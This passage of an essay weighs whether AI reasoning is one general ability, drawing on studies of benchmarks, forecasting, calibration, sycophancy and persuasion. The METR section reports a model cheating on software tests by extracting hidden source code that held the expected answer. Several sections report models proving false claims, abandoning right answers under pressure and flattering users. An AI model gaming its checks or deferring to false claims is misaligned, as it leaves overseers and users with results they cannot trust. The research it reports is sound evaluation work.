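If we treat the human verdicts as correct, we can calculate likelihood ratios from these figures. People accepted a counterexample 96 times, and Opus agreed in 84 of those cases (88%). They rejected one 204 times, and Opus accepted it in 96 of those cases (47%). Acceptance by Opus is therefore weak evidence that a counterexample works, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.9. Rejection is stronger evidence that it doesn't, with a ratio of about 0.24. When Opus rejected a counterexample, people accepted it only 10% of the time.

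The human raters also disagreed with one another. Cohen's kappa measures agreement, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. It ranged from 0.10 to 0.38 between pairs of human raters, and was 0.42 between Opus and the human majority judgment. Opus was therefore about as good as a typical rater at telling which counterexamples were better, but its threshold for accepting them was much lower.

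Accepting bad objections could also lead a reasoner to revise its views when it should not. In chains of 50 rounds that alternated between three models, definitions grew from an average of 11 words to 95. Opus's ratings of their accuracy rose slightly over the first two rounds and then stopped rising. The models seem to have added exceptions in response to spurious objections rather than made the definitions hard to fault, even though the share of counterexamples that Opus considered valid fell from 48% to 9%. But two of the three models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, were already old when the study came out, and the study did not have people do the same task for comparison. Philosophers improve their definitions over decades, but they might do no better than the models in a single sitting.

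### When the format causes the failure

A low score on a philosophical test can also come from the way a model presents its answers, as it did in some of the training experiments. In *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) took arguments from three Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy articles on moral theories. They gave models the premises and asked for the conclusion, or gave the conclusion and asked for the premises. One argument concerns a machine that would give its user a life of perfect pleasure cut off from reality. If only pleasure mattered, it would be irrational to refuse the machine, but refusing it is not irrational. Given these premises, the model has to conclude that pleasure is not the only thing of value in itself.

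Another model compared the answers with a reference list and calculated an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the tested model's answers that are right) and recall (the share of the right answers it found). A model that lists four conclusions, including the only right one, has a precision of 0.25, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 2 × 0.25 × 1 / 1.25 = 0.4. Twelve models scored between 0.39 and 0.51.

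Much of this apparent failure had little to do with moral reasoning. Models often listed several conclusions, as in the example. When the reference answer joined two claims with "and", they sometimes gave the claims separately and got no credit for either. Telling Claude Opus 4.5 how many premises to find raised its score on those questions from 0.51 to 0.66. Five models, each with the instructions that worked best for it, scored between 0.65 and 0.68.

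Those last figures are optimistic, since Kierans and colleagues chose the best instructions after seeing the results. When they gave all five models the same improved instructions, the average rose from 0.51 to 0.58. It isn't clear how much of the remaining shortfall comes from poor reasoning, because the marking model agreed only moderately with a human marker and nobody has measured how well philosophers would do.

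Higher scores would not show much about how models handle new moral arguments either. When the researchers removed the encyclopedia passage and left only the premises, most models did about as well or better. The arguments are famous, and the models had probably learned them in training, so on this test they may be recalling the accepted answers from memory.

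## Accuracy in mathematics, forecasting, professional work and research

Mathematicians wrote new problems for FrontierMath, a benchmark from Epoch AI, and kept the solutions private to stop models from answering from memory. Its hardest part, Tier 4, has research-level problems with definite answers that a program can check. At its launch in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the 50 problems. Epoch AI released a corrected set of 43 in June 2026. The technology news site QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set that September. The two sets differ a little, but the corrections can't explain most of the rise.

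ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can make sense of something unfamiliar, using small interactive games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trial and error. People can solve all of the games, while the best AI model scored about 0.5% when the benchmark came out in March 2026. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), published by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reports two scores for the model from the same day in September. The scores differ because of the harness, the software that passes a model its inputs, carries out its actions and manages what it can see of its earlier work. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features to manage what the model could see of its earlier work.

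The same model produced both scores, so the 37-point gap must come from the software around it. Similarly, a person may lose track of a long calculation in their head but finish it easily on paper. The foundation uses 62.7% to compare the model with others because they all get the standard harness. That is fair to the developers, but users always reach a model through some software. For them, the reasoner is the whole system, and results with one harness may not apply to another.

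### Forecasting

Nobody can look up the answer to a forecasting question, because the event has not happened yet. ForecastBench uses such questions to compare AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting events. Some questions are about data series such as share prices. The others, called market questions, come from platforms where people trade or pool their predictions.

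The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best, from Cassi AI, was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. The institute considers this significant because market questions often require judgment about one-off events, whereas data questions reward looking things up and calculating how often something has happened before.

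Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this comparison uses superforecasters' predictions from a single round in 2024, while the AI systems have kept improving. Good Judgment has a financial interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' services, but the Forecasting Research Institute accepts that its statistical adjustment for the time gap becomes less reliable over time. The institute plans a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

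In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) points out a more serious problem with the market questions. The question set includes each market's price from ten days before forecasts are due. Since a price is roughly the crowd's probability, a forecaster can do well by copying it. The table gives scores on market questions from August 2026. Each score is (1 − √B) × 100, where B is a Brier score adjusted for question difficulty, so higher is better.

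| Forecaster | Index |
|---|---|
| Someone who always says 50% | 50 |
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Someone who copies the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

The test models did barely better than always forecasting 50% when they weren't given the market price, and worse than copying the price when they were. Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 were significantly worse than the market. None was demonstrably better after a correction for the number of tests, which was needed because a few of 527 entries will look good by luck. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. A user who knows the market price should therefore update very little on most of these systems' forecasts, even if their scores look respectable. But the test models had no search tools, so they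 may have done badly because they lacked information about recent events.

From January to April 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus made a more direct comparison. Ten professional forecasters and a team of the best bots (programs that combine language models with research tools) answered the same 99 questions. The bot team's average score against the professionals was −1.25, where 0 means equally good. The margin of error ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the result was close to a tie. A year earlier, the bots had scored −20.

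The professionals still did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots tended to win by larger margins. Metaculus gives an older example of a large bot win, on whether youth unemployment in China would exceed 18% in August 2024. The professionals gave this a probability of 6%, because unemployment usually fell at that time of year. The bots gave it 62%, and unemployment did exceed 18%. The professionals' Brier score was 0.88 and the bots' was 0.14.

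An AI won one of Metaculus's seasonal cups for the first time on 5 September 2026, against hundreds of entrants. AIs also came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The win fits the trend in the other results, though a tournament win can involve luck.

It is hard to tell whether AI forecasters are equally accurate on every topic, because the 99 spring questions from Metaculus covered 17 categories, from elections to space, with only about six questions per category. In Metaculus's comparison by question type, the bots beat the professionals on numerical questions (3.47) but lost on yes-or-no (−2.51) and multiple-choice questions (−5.02). There were only nine multiple-choice questions, so the differences may be due to chance.

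The gap is clearer on conditional questions, such as how a Democratic election victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on these questions about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. They seemed not to fully understand the conditional format. Experts in the field think that AI has improved since then but remains worse than the best superforecasters, though they have not yet measured this. Policymakers need conditional forecasts most, because they want to know what will happen if they act.

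AI systems may also forecast well for a different reason than people do. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a writer who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, argues that AI systems' judgment is generally worse than people's, but that they make up for it with research. In half an hour, a model can do research that would take the writer a week. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian election board, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel. If this is right, good forecasts are weaker evidence of good judgment in an AI than in a person, and little evidence of how well the AI would handle questions that research can't settle.

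### Professional work

The study of Colombian law used multiple-choice questions, but lawyers rarely have a list of answers to choose from in their work. Professionals also do longer tasks, which are easier to test in software than in most professions because a program can run the finished code and check whether it works.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates leading AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on tasks of this kind in June. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its usual harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

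The estimate of its ability depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating:

- If cheating counts as failure, the time horizon is about 11 hours, with a plausible range from 5 to 40.
- If METR discards those attempts, it is 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400.
- If cheating counts as success, it is over 270 hours.

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

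Cheating of this sort takes skill, because a model that finds a flaw in the checker has solved a real problem, though not the one the user cares about. Automatic checks make a record easy to collect, but they don't guarantee that it measures what people think it does. A test in which experts read the work closely is slower and more subjective, but harder to cheat in this way.

### Research without an automatic check

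In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents, which are models that can run programs, search the web and work unattended. They took the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each question to an agent. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when data in tables no longer resembles the data a model was built for. Each paper's authors graded the work on their question, since they had just spent months on it and few people would understand it as well.

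Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model usage, and additional credits for experiments. Most colleagues the researchers surveyed beforehand expected the agents to get stuck in endless errors, but the agents did all the engineering themselves. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset their papers. The graders still gave the papers scores of 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

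The agents began well, with ideas much like the authors' own early ones. But within ten hours they abandoned their most ambitious ideas because of small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. The persona agent had planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they did not work, and argued that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded that agent's paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

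The agents also held on to weak ideas too long, after giving up good ones too easily. They had a separate copy of the model review their drafts, and it never recommended acceptance. Both agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats instead of starting again with a new approach. They also gave too much weight to the one outside reviewing tool that liked their early drafts. In both mistakes the agents weighed evidence badly, treating a small experiment as decisive and a long series of bad reviews as a sign that the wording needed work.

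Yet the AI reviews contained many of the human experts' criticisms. One review made Nguyen's main point, that a failure with six hand-designed statistics does not show that nothing else would work. Similarly, Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that models wrote faulty proof steps that they rejected when shown them in isolation. So the agents may have failed to use judgment that the same model could exercise in another role. But Kirgis and colleagues note that both papers were bad, so they can't tell whether the reviewer recognised bad work or would have rejected anything.

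Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent, so they did not fail for lack of resources. To find out whether the software was to blame, the researchers repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own harness. This agent did find real data, but it spent its whole budget in just over two days and again produced an underpowered study with nothing new. It reported its negative result honestly, although METR had caught the same model cheating on software tasks. A model's honesty may be no more consistent across settings than its skill.

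The study is better evidence of how agents fail than of how far they are behind people. Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the core researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, and they acknowledge that this could have influenced the study. No people attempted the same questions in six days, so we don't know how well a good researcher would have done.

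### Lack of knowledge or weak reasoning

People can fail at a task because they don't know enough or because they reason badly with what they know. In *LINGOLY-TOO*, Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two in AI models using 82 problems from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, a competition for school pupils. Each problem gives words or sentences in an unfamiliar language with translations, and the solver has to work out the rules and translate something new. Solvers don't need to know the language beforehand, but a model that does can answer without working out the rules.

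The researchers therefore disguised the languages by swapping letters while preserving their rules. In Turkish, for example, the ending that means "without" is -siz after e or i, -suz after o or u, -süz after ö or ü, and -sız after a or ı. Swapping vowels at random would break this pattern and might make the problem impossible to solve. The disguised versions keep each pair of vowels together, so a solver can find the rule by the same steps as in the original.

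The best models got about 59% of answers right on the original problems and at most 48% on the disguised ones. Scores fell much further for some well-known languages, by 59 percentage points on the Japanese and Finnish problems. They fell by a similar amount on five problems that the organisers had not yet put online, so the models had not simply memorised the answers. Knowledge of a language also helped models that could not reason out the answer. When the researchers removed the information needed to solve the problems, GPT-4o got 8% of the original answers right but only 2% of the disguised ones.

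Strange spelling might make a problem harder even for someone who reasons well. To measure this, Khouja and colleagues randomly gave 172 people either the original or a disguised version of one of six easier problems. The disguise lowered their scores by 5.7 points, although most of them presumably did not know the languages. It lowered reasoning models' scores on the same problems by 5.8 points, so the models' drop on easier problems may reflect unfamiliar spelling more than lost knowledge.

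The problems don't require outside knowledge, so a lack of it can't explain the rest of the failures. The best models got about two fifths of the answers wrong on the original problems, even though they could use their knowledge of the languages. GPT-5, the best model on the disguised problems, scored 81% at the easiest level and at most 31% at the hardest. The scoring gives no credit for nearly correct answers, which makes the models look somewhat worse. But manual checks of one model's reasoning found that it repeated the same analysis and reached different conclusions.

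GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and newer models would probably do better. The method will stay useful longer than the scores, because researchers can disguise the same problems in new ways for each new model.

### One ability or several

These results are uneven, and both sides of the debate about a single ability can claim them.

The best argument that reasoning is a single ability is that much of the unevenness in models' performance comes from outside their reasoning. GPT-6 Astra's score on unfamiliar games rose from 62.7% to 99.9% when only the software around it changed. The test models' scores on ForecastBench rose from near chance to respectable when the models received one number. On this view, a model reasons about equally well on all tasks but does badly where it lacks information, memory or tools.

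*Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* supports this view. Sharma, Nadela and Matteson tested 29 models on 428 questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard academic questions. Models' estimated overall ability correlated at 0.81 with their ability in mathematics and at 0.86 with their ability in the humanities and social sciences. A question's subject explained almost nothing about which models got it right.

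The study's most striking figure is less informative. Sharma and colleagues report that a general factor accounts for 99.8% of the common variation, but they calculated this from a model that already assumed a single factor. Their formula is

ω = (Σλ)² / [(Σλ)² + Σ(1 − λ²)],

where λ is the strength of each question's link to the factor. With 428 questions, ω would be about 0.95 even if every link were as weak as 0.2. The correlations are better evidence, although they too are somewhat inflated, because the score for the whole exam includes the questions from each subject.

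The best case for separate skills begins with systems that fell short despite having everything they needed. Forecasting systems that did well on ordinary questions did worse on conditional ones, where the same research would have helped. The research agents had tools, money, time and dozens of reviews, and made poor use of them. General progress has not always improved forecasting either. On Metaculus's leaderboard for individual models, OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scores 11.3, and the company's much newer GPT-5.5 scores 10.9. The difference is too small to show a decline, but if reasoning were a single growing ability, GPT-5.5 should have scored higher.

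Results on new benchmarks also support this side. Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, examined 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used. At least one of the companies' models had reached 80% on 27 of them, and 23 of the other 25 dated from 2024 or 2025. Models often do well on established tests of an ability and then score lower on a new one. Deveci and Ataman conclude that gains are often specific to a benchmark and don't extend to the type of reasoning it is supposed to test. However, they concede that the new tests may just be harder. Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose from 5% to nearly 100% in fourteen months, which fits steady improvement on a difficult test at least as well as it fits benchmark-specific gains.

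Missing information and missing tools explain some of the low scores well, and both are compatible with a single reasoning ability. Missing feedback during training fits better with the view that reasoning is several abilities. The research agents may plausibly have failed because developers can't reward good judgment over a week-long project as easily as they can reward a correct proof. If so, training on proofs did not teach the models that judgment. The distinction matters to users because they can provide documents or better software with a question, but can't easily provide a skill that the model never learned.

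## Whether calibration and resistance to bias grow with ability

A model that lacks a skill would do less harm if it gave low confidence to its wrong answers and if a mistaken user could not talk it out of its right ones. If reasoning strength is one thing, a model that solves harder problems should also be better at recognising its own errors and harder to mislead, because strong reasoning includes weighing and revising conclusions as well as drawing them.

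### Confidence and difficulty

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models from 2024 and 2025 six sets of questions and asked them how likely each answer was to be right (*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*). The models' average confidence was 88%, but only 79% of their answers were right. Like people, they were overconfident on hard questions, such as logic puzzles from a law school admission test, and underconfident on easy questions about science and reading.

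This pattern makes it hard to tell whether better models are better calibrated. Suppose two models state 85% confidence in every answer, and one gets 60% right while the other gets 85% right. The first looks overconfident and the second looks well calibrated, but neither model's stated confidence helps identify its wrong answers. On a test hard enough that the second model got only 60% right, it would look just as overconfident as the first. A fair comparison therefore needs a test on which the models are about equally accurate.

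Michael and colleagues built a test called LifeEval that comes close to this. It gives the model a person's sex and an age they have reached. The model guesses their age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Official US life tables give the true probability. The best possible guesses would score only 56.8%, and ten of the 11 models scored between 53% and 54.5%.

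Their calibration differed much more. Expected calibration error, a common measure, groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between each group's average confidence and the share of its answers that were right. The error was 0.037 for the five reasoning models and 0.150 for the other six. Claude Sonnet 3.7 averaged 53.1% confidence and scored 54.5%, while Claude Haiku 3 averaged 79.8% confidence and scored 53.0%.

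This supports the assumption, since the reasoning models are generally more capable. But the models may have seen the life tables in training, and remembering a probability is different from noticing a mistake in a proof.

In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), more recent models were poorly calibrated on logic questions. GPT-5.4 had a calibration error of 0.483 when it stated its confidence before solving them. Claude Sonnet 4.6's error was 0.341 when it stated its confidence before solving and 0.472 when it did so afterwards. The chance that it gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one also fell, from 77% to 70%, where 50% would mean its confidence was useless for telling them apart. Both models were better calibrated on trivia. The two studies used different tests, so their figures are not directly comparable, but more recent models are evidently not always well calibrated.

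### What RLVR does to confidence

RLVR rewards only correctness, so it penalizes a confident error no more than a hesitant one. Damani, Puri and colleagues tested the effect on Qwen2.5-7B in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). They used questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, but removed some of the relevant paragraphs, so the model often lacked the information it needed. RLVR raised its accuracy on these questions from 39.7% to 63.0%. On six other sets of questions, its accuracy rose only from 53.3% to 53.9%, while its calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

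A model that gave every answer 100% confidence and got 53.9% right would have an error of 0.461, so the trained model probably did almost exactly that. Its confidence was also no help in telling right answers from wrong ones.

Damani and colleagues then trained another copy with a reward that takes confidence into account:

reward = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. The penalty is the Brier score. If an answer has a 10% chance of being right, claiming certainty has an expected reward of 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, while stating 10% has an expected reward of 0.1 − 0.09 = 0.01.

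An answer with a probability p of being right scores p² on average if the model states its confidence as p, and less if it states any other confidence. Because p² increases with p, the model still does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. A logarithmic penalty would not guarantee this, because an answer with a 30% chance of being right and a stated confidence of 30% would score −0.31 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% would score 0.

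The new reward cut the calibration error on the six other sets to 0.21, and accuracy was slightly higher, at 56.2%. Both copies started from the same base model and trained on the same questions, so the difference in calibration came from the reward. Calibration therefore depends heavily on how developers train a model, and greater accuracy does not guarantee it.

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) also reports that RLVR makes models overconfident. On competition mathematics, RLVR raised Qwen3-8B's average confidence from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Unlike Damani and colleagues, Ma and colleagues found that a combined reward lowered accuracy. They argue that the two goals conflict because, when a model is overconfident, changes that make right answers more likely also tend to raise its confidence. Damani and colleagues' proof describes the best final result,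 which may be hard to reach in training.

Ma and colleagues addressed this by rewarding the reasoning only for correctness and the confidence statement only for calibration. This matched the accuracy of ordinary RLVR and cut the calibration error to 0.128, from 0.435 in the original model. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) instead improved calibration by fine-tuning models before reinforcement learning to state suitable confidence.

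These experiments used small models. The commercial reasoning models that did well on LifeEval may also have had some calibration training, but their developers do not publish enough detail for outsiders to know.

### Tests that reward guessing

Benchmarks encourage the same fault. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that models state falsehoods confidently partly because most tests penalise admitting uncertainty. Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. The first answers "I don't know" to the remaining 40 and scores 60. The second guesses on those 40, with a 10% chance of being right each time, and scores 64 on average. The second model ranks higher, although it gives about 36 confident wrong answers and the first gives none.

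If the scoring deducted a point for each wrong answer, the guessing model would score only 28. Kalai and colleagues want the benchmarks that dominate leaderboards to adopt similar scoring. They think adding separate tests for false statements would not be enough, because developers would still want to do well on the main benchmarks.

Guessing is only part of the explanation, since Kalai and colleagues argue that errors also arise in pre-training when a model cannot distinguish true statements from false ones. But the example shows that a model's benchmark score can rise while its reliability falls, so a user who treats the score as a measure of ability would choose the wrong model.

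### Agreeing with a mistaken user

Early research suggested that sycophancy might get worse as models become more capable. Perez and colleagues found that larger models more often repeated the answer a user preferred, as *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) recounts. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reports that this result did not hold for OpenAI's base models.

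Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025), in *BrokenMath*, ran a controlled test of sycophancy with 504 problems from 2025 mathematics competitions. They used a model to turn each problem into a plausible but false statement, and an International Mathematical Olympiad medallist checked the results. For example, one problem asks for the difference between the largest and smallest possible areas of a hexagon, and the altered version asks for a proof that the difference is 40. A model counts as sycophantic if it "proves" the false statement without noticing the flaw.

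GPT-5 did this least, in 29.0% of cases, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did it most, in 70.2%. Across the ten models, sycophancy had a correlation of −0.62 with the share of original problems that a model solved, so stronger models tended to be less sycophantic. The main exception was DeepSeek-V3.1, which solved the third-largest share, and without it the correlation would be −0.88. Size alone did not help, since the largest Qwen model was more sycophantic (65.1%) than one with about a sixtieth as many parameters (55.6%).

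But a model can also fail this test because the mathematics is too hard for it, without deferring to anyone. Petrov and colleagues therefore separated the proof problems that each model could solve in their original form from those it could not. The table shows how often four models "proved" the false versions of the problems in each group.

| Model | Could solve the original | Could not solve the original |
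|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21.5% | 47.7% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 34.6% | 46.8% |
| Grok 4 | 41.0% | 45.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 42.4% | 43.2% |

GPT-5 was much harder to mislead than the other three models, but only on problems it could solve. Its lower overall rate of being misled thus comes from knowing more mathematics and using that knowledge when a user is wrong. GPT-OSS-120B also had the knowledge, but was hardly any harder to mislead because of it. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Still, a model's good record on easier questions is no assurance to a user whose question is beyond its ability.

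Other tests give less support to the idea that ability protects against sycophancy. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), OpenAI's reasoning model o3 gave up right answers under false pressure more often than GPT-4.1 did (18% versus 13%). The study's explanation is that GPT-4.1 was already strongly biased towards accepting statements before the pressure began, so it had little room to agree more.

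*Internal Reasoning vs. External Control* (2026) reports that wrong hints on hard arithmetic swayed stronger models more than they swayed GPT-3.5. In the failures it examined, of which there were only eight, the stronger model worked out the right answer, noted that the hint was wrong, and then gave the hinted answer anyway.

Good reasoners revise their conclusions, so changing an answer is not always a failure. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) distinguishes regressive sycophancy, where pressure turns a right answer into a wrong one, from progressive sycophancy, where it does the reverse. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) describes an experiment in which the question "are you sure?", which contains no argument, changed 46% of answers on average across ten models. A good reasoner might check its work when asked this, but it would rarely need to change so many answers.

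Outside mathematics, sycophancy is often flattery. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* describes a study in which 11 models protected users' self-image far more than people did. In 48% of moral conflicts, the models sided with whichever party the user claimed to be. The study also found that this behaviour was rewarded in the data that developers use to teach models what people prefer. Better reasoning would not remove that incentive.

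Ability therefore helps a model detect a user's mistake, while training affects whether it corrects the user. Models also give in more readily to an objection sent as the next message in a conversation than to the same objection when they compare it side by side with the original answer. A user who wants an honest assessment is better off asking for the comparison, preferably without revealing which side is theirs.

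### Mistakes that people make too

Suppose that either Mary has an ace and another player has a king, or John has a queen and another player has a jack. Suppose also that Sally has a king. It does not follow that Mary has an ace, because John could have a queen and another player a jack while Sally has a king. About 60% of people say that it does follow.

According to the erotetic theory of reasoning, named after the Greek word for questioning, people make this error because they treat the first statement as a question with two possible answers. Sally's king seems to match the first answer, so they discard the second too early.

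In *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025) used a program based on the theory to generate 383 problems on which the theory predicts a fallacy. They asked 38 models what, if anything, followed in each problem. They measured general ability by each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers.

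The theory predicted a larger share of stronger models' errors, with a rank correlation of 0.36 between ability and that share. For example, if two models each make 60 errors, and the theory predicts 20 of the weaker model's and 30 of the stronger model's, the share rises from a third to a half. Stronger models did not give more correct answers, and the study found no significant change in how often they committed the predicted fallacies.

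In this example, the number of predicted fallacies also rises, as it must if total errors stay the same. The study may have missed such a rise because total errors varied so much between models. The best model got 91.7% of its answers right and the worst got 18.6%.

The result does not show that AI reasoning gets worse with ability, because the researchers chose problems designed to cause fallacies, the correlation is modest, and people's votes on Chatbot Arena reflect style as well as reasoning. It also does not show that models reason internally as people do, although reversing the order of the premises prevented many fallacies, as it does in people. Whether resistance to these fallacies grows with ability remains open, particularly for newer models given more time to reason.

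Human-like errors are nonetheless a problem for users because they are harder to notice. Someone who would wrongly conclude that Mary has an ace is unlikely to object when a model gives the same answer, whereas a random error would probably look strange.

### Confusing a belief with a fact

A model that cannot distinguish what a user believes from what is true will also struggle to assess the user's argument. Suzgun and colleagues used KaBLE, a benchmark of 13,000 questions, to test whether 24 models could make this distinction. For example, a user might say they believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, then ask whether they believe it. The right answer is yes, but a model may say no because the capital is Canberra.

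The models checked facts well but were worse at identifying what a user believed when the belief was false. *Belief in the Machine* (2024), an early version of the study, tests models on true and false claims and on the beliefs of the user and named third parties. The error is almost the opposite of sycophancy, because the model corrects the user so readily that it gets their belief wrong. Claude Opus 4 made a similar mistake about Aunt Dahlia when it treated a report of a moral belief as a moral claim.

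The models may understand beliefs but misread the question as a request to check a fact. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) investigates this by varying the wording across 18 verbs and by requiring, allowing or forbidding fact-checking. If phrasing explains much of the failure, developers could fix it with training or clearer instructions, without making the models better reasoners. KaBLE shows that skill at checking facts is not enough to answer questions about beliefs, but it does not show how far the remaining failures depend on general ability.

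### Persuasion and truth

Early AI systems were about as persuasive as ordinary people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared recent models with much stronger human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policy issues, had time to prepare, and could win cash prizes. In text conversations, the debaters moved people's agreement with a policy by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a neutral chat. The AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

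In a separate experiment, AI persuaded people to give an extra 21 pence of a £1 bonus to charity, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. Five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much they write. They averaged 294 words per message, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The limit also reduced its factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12.

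Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Listeners were also very bad at noticing inaccuracy. The share of false claims in a conversation correlated at only 0.05 with their sense that the other side had made things up.

Models have become more persuasive as they have become more capable, but this does not make their conclusions more reliable. A convincing case is weaker evidence for a claim when the arguer can argue almost as well for false claims. Suppose a modest arguer can make a convincing case for 50% of true claims and 10% of false ones. A convincing case from them has a likelihood ratio of 5, which raises a user's probability that the claim is true from 0.5 to 0.83. If a brilliant arguer can do this for 95% of true claims and 90% of false ones, the ratio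 is only 1.06, and the probability rises to just 0.51.

A brilliant arguer's case can still be useful, because it may contain facts or steps the user can check. A model's choice of side can also be evidence if the model reached its verdict before looking for reasons and has a good record on similar questions. But the user who asked about future generations cannot check the reasons, and found them convincing mainly because they were fluent. That user could ask a fresh copy of the model to defend the argument the first copy called unsound. If the defence is as convincing as the criticism, the user should give little weight to how convincing either feels.

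## Inferring reliability on unchecked questions from checked ones

If the user ignores how convincing the model's reasons feel, the main evidence left is its record in mathematics. Getting from that record to the verdict on future generations takes three premises:

1. The model is reliable on questions that people can check.
2. The same ability governs its answers to questions that nobody can check.
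3. Nothing else interferes with those answers.

If all three premises are true, the model's judgments on unchecked questions deserve weight, though less if any premise is only partly true. Carl Shulman's plan to find the AI system that does best on verifiable questions and then trust it on philosophy depends on the same argument.

### Objections to each premise

Even an excellent record may not establish the first premise, because the checks behind it can be poor. Reed (2026) notes in *The Goodhart Singularity* that software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-Bench, a benchmark of programming tasks. Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less useful once people aim at it, so training a model to satisfy the graders may raise its scores without improving the software it writes. If the questions were new to the model, the premise is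 easier to defend for mathematics than for most subjects, because proof-checking software accepts a proof only if every step is valid.

Reed mainly argues against something like the second premise. He thinks AI systems become good at what they practise and do not develop a single general ability. For example, training has taught Claude to write compellingly about the card game Dominion, but he doubts that such training could produce a winning player, because it favours advice that looks good over strategies that win. Similarly, a model that has read thousands of philosophy papers may have learned what a good argument looks like without learning which arguments are good.

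Philosophy differs from Reed's clearest examples, which are activities like winning a knife fight that people write about but don't carry out in writing. He accepts that models do best when the text is the work itself, as it is with code. Philosophical arguments are also text, so a model's training includes real arguments, objections and replies. But nobody can check an argument about unborn people by running it, as a programmer can with code.

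Bentham's Bulldog defends the second premise by pointing out that people know some things about philosophy, and that AI can plausibly mimic whatever lets them know those things. Bentham's Bulldog also responds to the worry that philosophy may need a different kind of reasoning, saying that Shulman's plan gets us about as close to the right answers as we can get. Even if that is true, the best available method might not be good enough to rely on.

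The third premise can fail even if the model has the right ability. Carlsmith's *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* distinguishes between being capable of the kind of philosophy people would endorse on reflection and being disposed to do it. A capable model might still flatter the user or repeat whatever view its developers prefer. Training discourages this in mathematics, where flattery does not make a proof valid, but may reward it in ethics.

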